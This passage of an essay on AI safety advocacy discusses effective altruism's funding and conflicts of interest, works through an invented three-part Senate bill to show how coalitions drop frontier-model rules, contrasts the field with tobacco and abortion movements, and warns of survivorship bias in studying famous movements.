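The charge about handing over the future is harder to assess. *Suicidal Compassion* (Hendrycks, 2026) makes a similar one, warning that utilitarians at AI companies imagine a universe full of blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to create it. Someone who cares only about total happiness could think this way if AIs turned out to be happier than people. It is unclear how many effective altruists think this way, since the movement's usual argument for AI safety treats extinction as a catastrophe. Hendrycks also runs the Center for AI Safety, which has taken Coefficient Giving's money, so accepting that money evidently doesn't oblige anyone to agree with effective altruists.

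The main reply is that effective altruists worked on the problem when hardly anybody else would. Until recently most academics regarded research on existential risk from AI as "very fringe," the AI professor David Krueger told Transformer. Another researcher compared academics' suspicion to how people react to someone recruiting for a religion. Even people leaving the movement give it credit for this early work. *The soul of EA is in trouble* describes a wave of former effective altruists who now say only that they work on AI safety, and sums up their attitude as "They pointed us to the right problem – thanks; we'll take it from here."

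Effective altruists deserve credit for warning about AI early, though they share it with Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose institute is older than effective altruism. The early warnings also did some harm, because Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* was part of the inspiration for OpenAI. And having been right early doesn't remove a conflict of interest. Williams's objection is strongest against effective altruists who want to lead a campaign for a ban, and much weaker against those who test models or study how to control them, for whom knowing the companies well is often an advantage.

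### A bill with three parts

An invented example shows how a coalition could lose the part that AI safety cares about. A parents' group, a union and an AI safety group jointly back a Senate bill. It has rules on chatbots for children, protections for workers whom AI replaces, and independent testing of frontier models before companies use or release them. The bill needs 60 votes to get past a filibuster, and the three groups count the likely votes for each version:

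| Version of the bill | Votes |
|---|---|
| All three parts | 54 |
| Without the child safety rules | 47 |
| Without the job protections | 61 |
| Without the frontier model rules | 64 |

The coalition has to drop either the jobs provisions or the frontier model rules from its bill. If it decides by majority, it will drop the frontier model rules, because the union wants to keep its own part and the parents prefer the version with more than enough votes to pass. Nobody has acted in bad faith, but the AI safety group has spent its money and staff time on a law that does nothing about catastrophic risk, and senators can now say that they have dealt with AI.

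An agreed core demand would change this. Suppose the three groups had promised at the start not to support any bill without independent testing of frontier models. They would then have to drop the job protections, and the bill would pass with 61 votes. But the union would have little reason to make that promise unless the AI safety group offered something in return, such as a commitment to campaign for a separate jobs bill in the next session. If the union turned against the bill and took two senators with it, the bill would fail with 59 votes. If the union refused the offer, the groups would at least learn this before the campaign rather than in the last week of negotiations.

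A right to leave helps less than it seems to. If the AI safety group left over the loss of the frontier rules and three senators followed, the bill would still pass with 61 votes. If five followed, it would fail, and the threat of leaving might have saved the frontier rules. But the group would then be known for defeating a child safety bill. Even a group with no votes to withdraw could leave and say publicly that the new law doesn't cover catastrophic risk.

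Separate organizations matter most after the law passes. If the three groups had merged, most members of the new body would then have what they wanted, and its staff would probably move on to the next problem with chatbots or layoffs. An AI safety group that kept its own staff, donors and mailing list could propose the frontier rules again the following year, but without the popular child safety rules to help them pass. That is a serious loss.

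The group could reduce that loss by working on the details of the child safety section. If that section created an independent body with the power to examine models, a later law could extend its work to frontier models, whereas age checks on chatbots would give a later law nothing to extend. Trippenbach and colleagues hope for this kind of spillover, and it depends on somebody paying attention to those clauses while everyone else focuses on getting enough votes.

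These arrangements are a reasonably good answer to Leicht's worry that simpler causes will take over, but they do little about his worry that opponents will call the whole coalition a product of AI safety money.

### Where AI differs from the earlier cases

The bishops who started the National Right to Life Committee let it become independent after five years, and John Muir had been dead for a century when the Sierra Club criticized him. AI safety's founders, by contrast, are alive and still fund the field. Coefficient Giving alone has given more than $205 million to work on advanced AI since January 2024, by Transformer's count. Federal agencies have shown little interest in funding research on how to make AI systems do what people want, and the main training programs depend on the same few donors. But new people are arriving quickly, and applications to MATS, one of those programs, grew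 about twentyfold in three years.

Some founders of the AI safety movement also work inside the AI industry, whereas nobody who started the campaign against smoking went on to run a cigarette company. The researcher Daniel Filan said that if people deeply worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, "you might think that something was going wrong." Organizations that check the companies also have ties to them. METR, which evaluates frontier models, has a founder and several researchers who came from AI companies, and it has hired people from effective altruist organizations. Transformer's sources generally thought people handled these ties in good faith, but the ties still look like a conflict of interest to an outsider. The ties also have advantages, since insiders know what the companies are building. And while tobacco companies denied the danger of their products,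 AI company leaders often announce the danger of theirs and say it is why they must build the technology before somebody worse does.

The harms also differ. By 1964 smoking had killed a great many people, and in the 1980s some Americans still remembered Hiroshima. AI already causes some harms, but nobody has experienced the loss of human control over it. Waging Nonviolence's *Where is the AI safety movement?* lists this among the obstacles to a mass movement, because people find it hard to get angry about distant, abstract dangers.

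There may also be very little time. The FDA gained authority over tobacco 45 years after the Surgeon General's report, and *Dobbs* came 49 years after *Roe*. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety research group Apollo Research, compares three months at the frontier of AI to three years elsewhere. If he is even roughly right, waiting a generation for public attitudes to change would be too slow to help, however well it worked before. Sharing decisions with new partners would also be harder, because trust takes time.

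### Learning from famous movements

A more basic problem is that people usually draw lessons from movements they have heard of. Suppose 200 causes tried to broaden their support, 160 with local organizers and 40 without, and one in ten of each group became famous. A historian who studied the 20 famous causes would find local organizers in 16 of them and might call local organizing the key to success, even though causes without it were just as likely to become famous.

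An article in Waging Nonviolence shows how easy it is to draw lessons only from movements that succeeded. Written by a member of Social Change Lab, it names five ingredients that decide whether a movement takes off, including a trigger event and a leader with a compelling story. It mentions Greta Thunberg, who began by protesting alone outside the Swedish parliament and later inspired millions of students. Many other teenagers must have protested alone without getting any coverage. Similarly, people tend to call an event a trigger only after a movement has grown out of it.

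The bias probably makes the prospects of a movement worried about its reputation look better than they are. Environmentalists, opponents of smoking and opponents of abortion all grew despite the distrust they faced. If distrust destroyed other movements while they were small, those movements left few records and few historians looked for them. Lucy Page Gaston's league against cigarettes would be much more obscure if a later movement had not succeeded with the same cause. Even the nuclear freeze, which neither government adopted, was an unusual failure because it first became a mass movement.

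Nathanson's study of tobacco and guns helps by comparing a successful movement with a less successful one, but both movements were well known too. A better method would be to choose the movements before knowing how they turned out. A researcher could list every citizens' group that testified to Congress on public health in 1970, record how each was trying to win support, and see which still existed or had won anything twenty years later.
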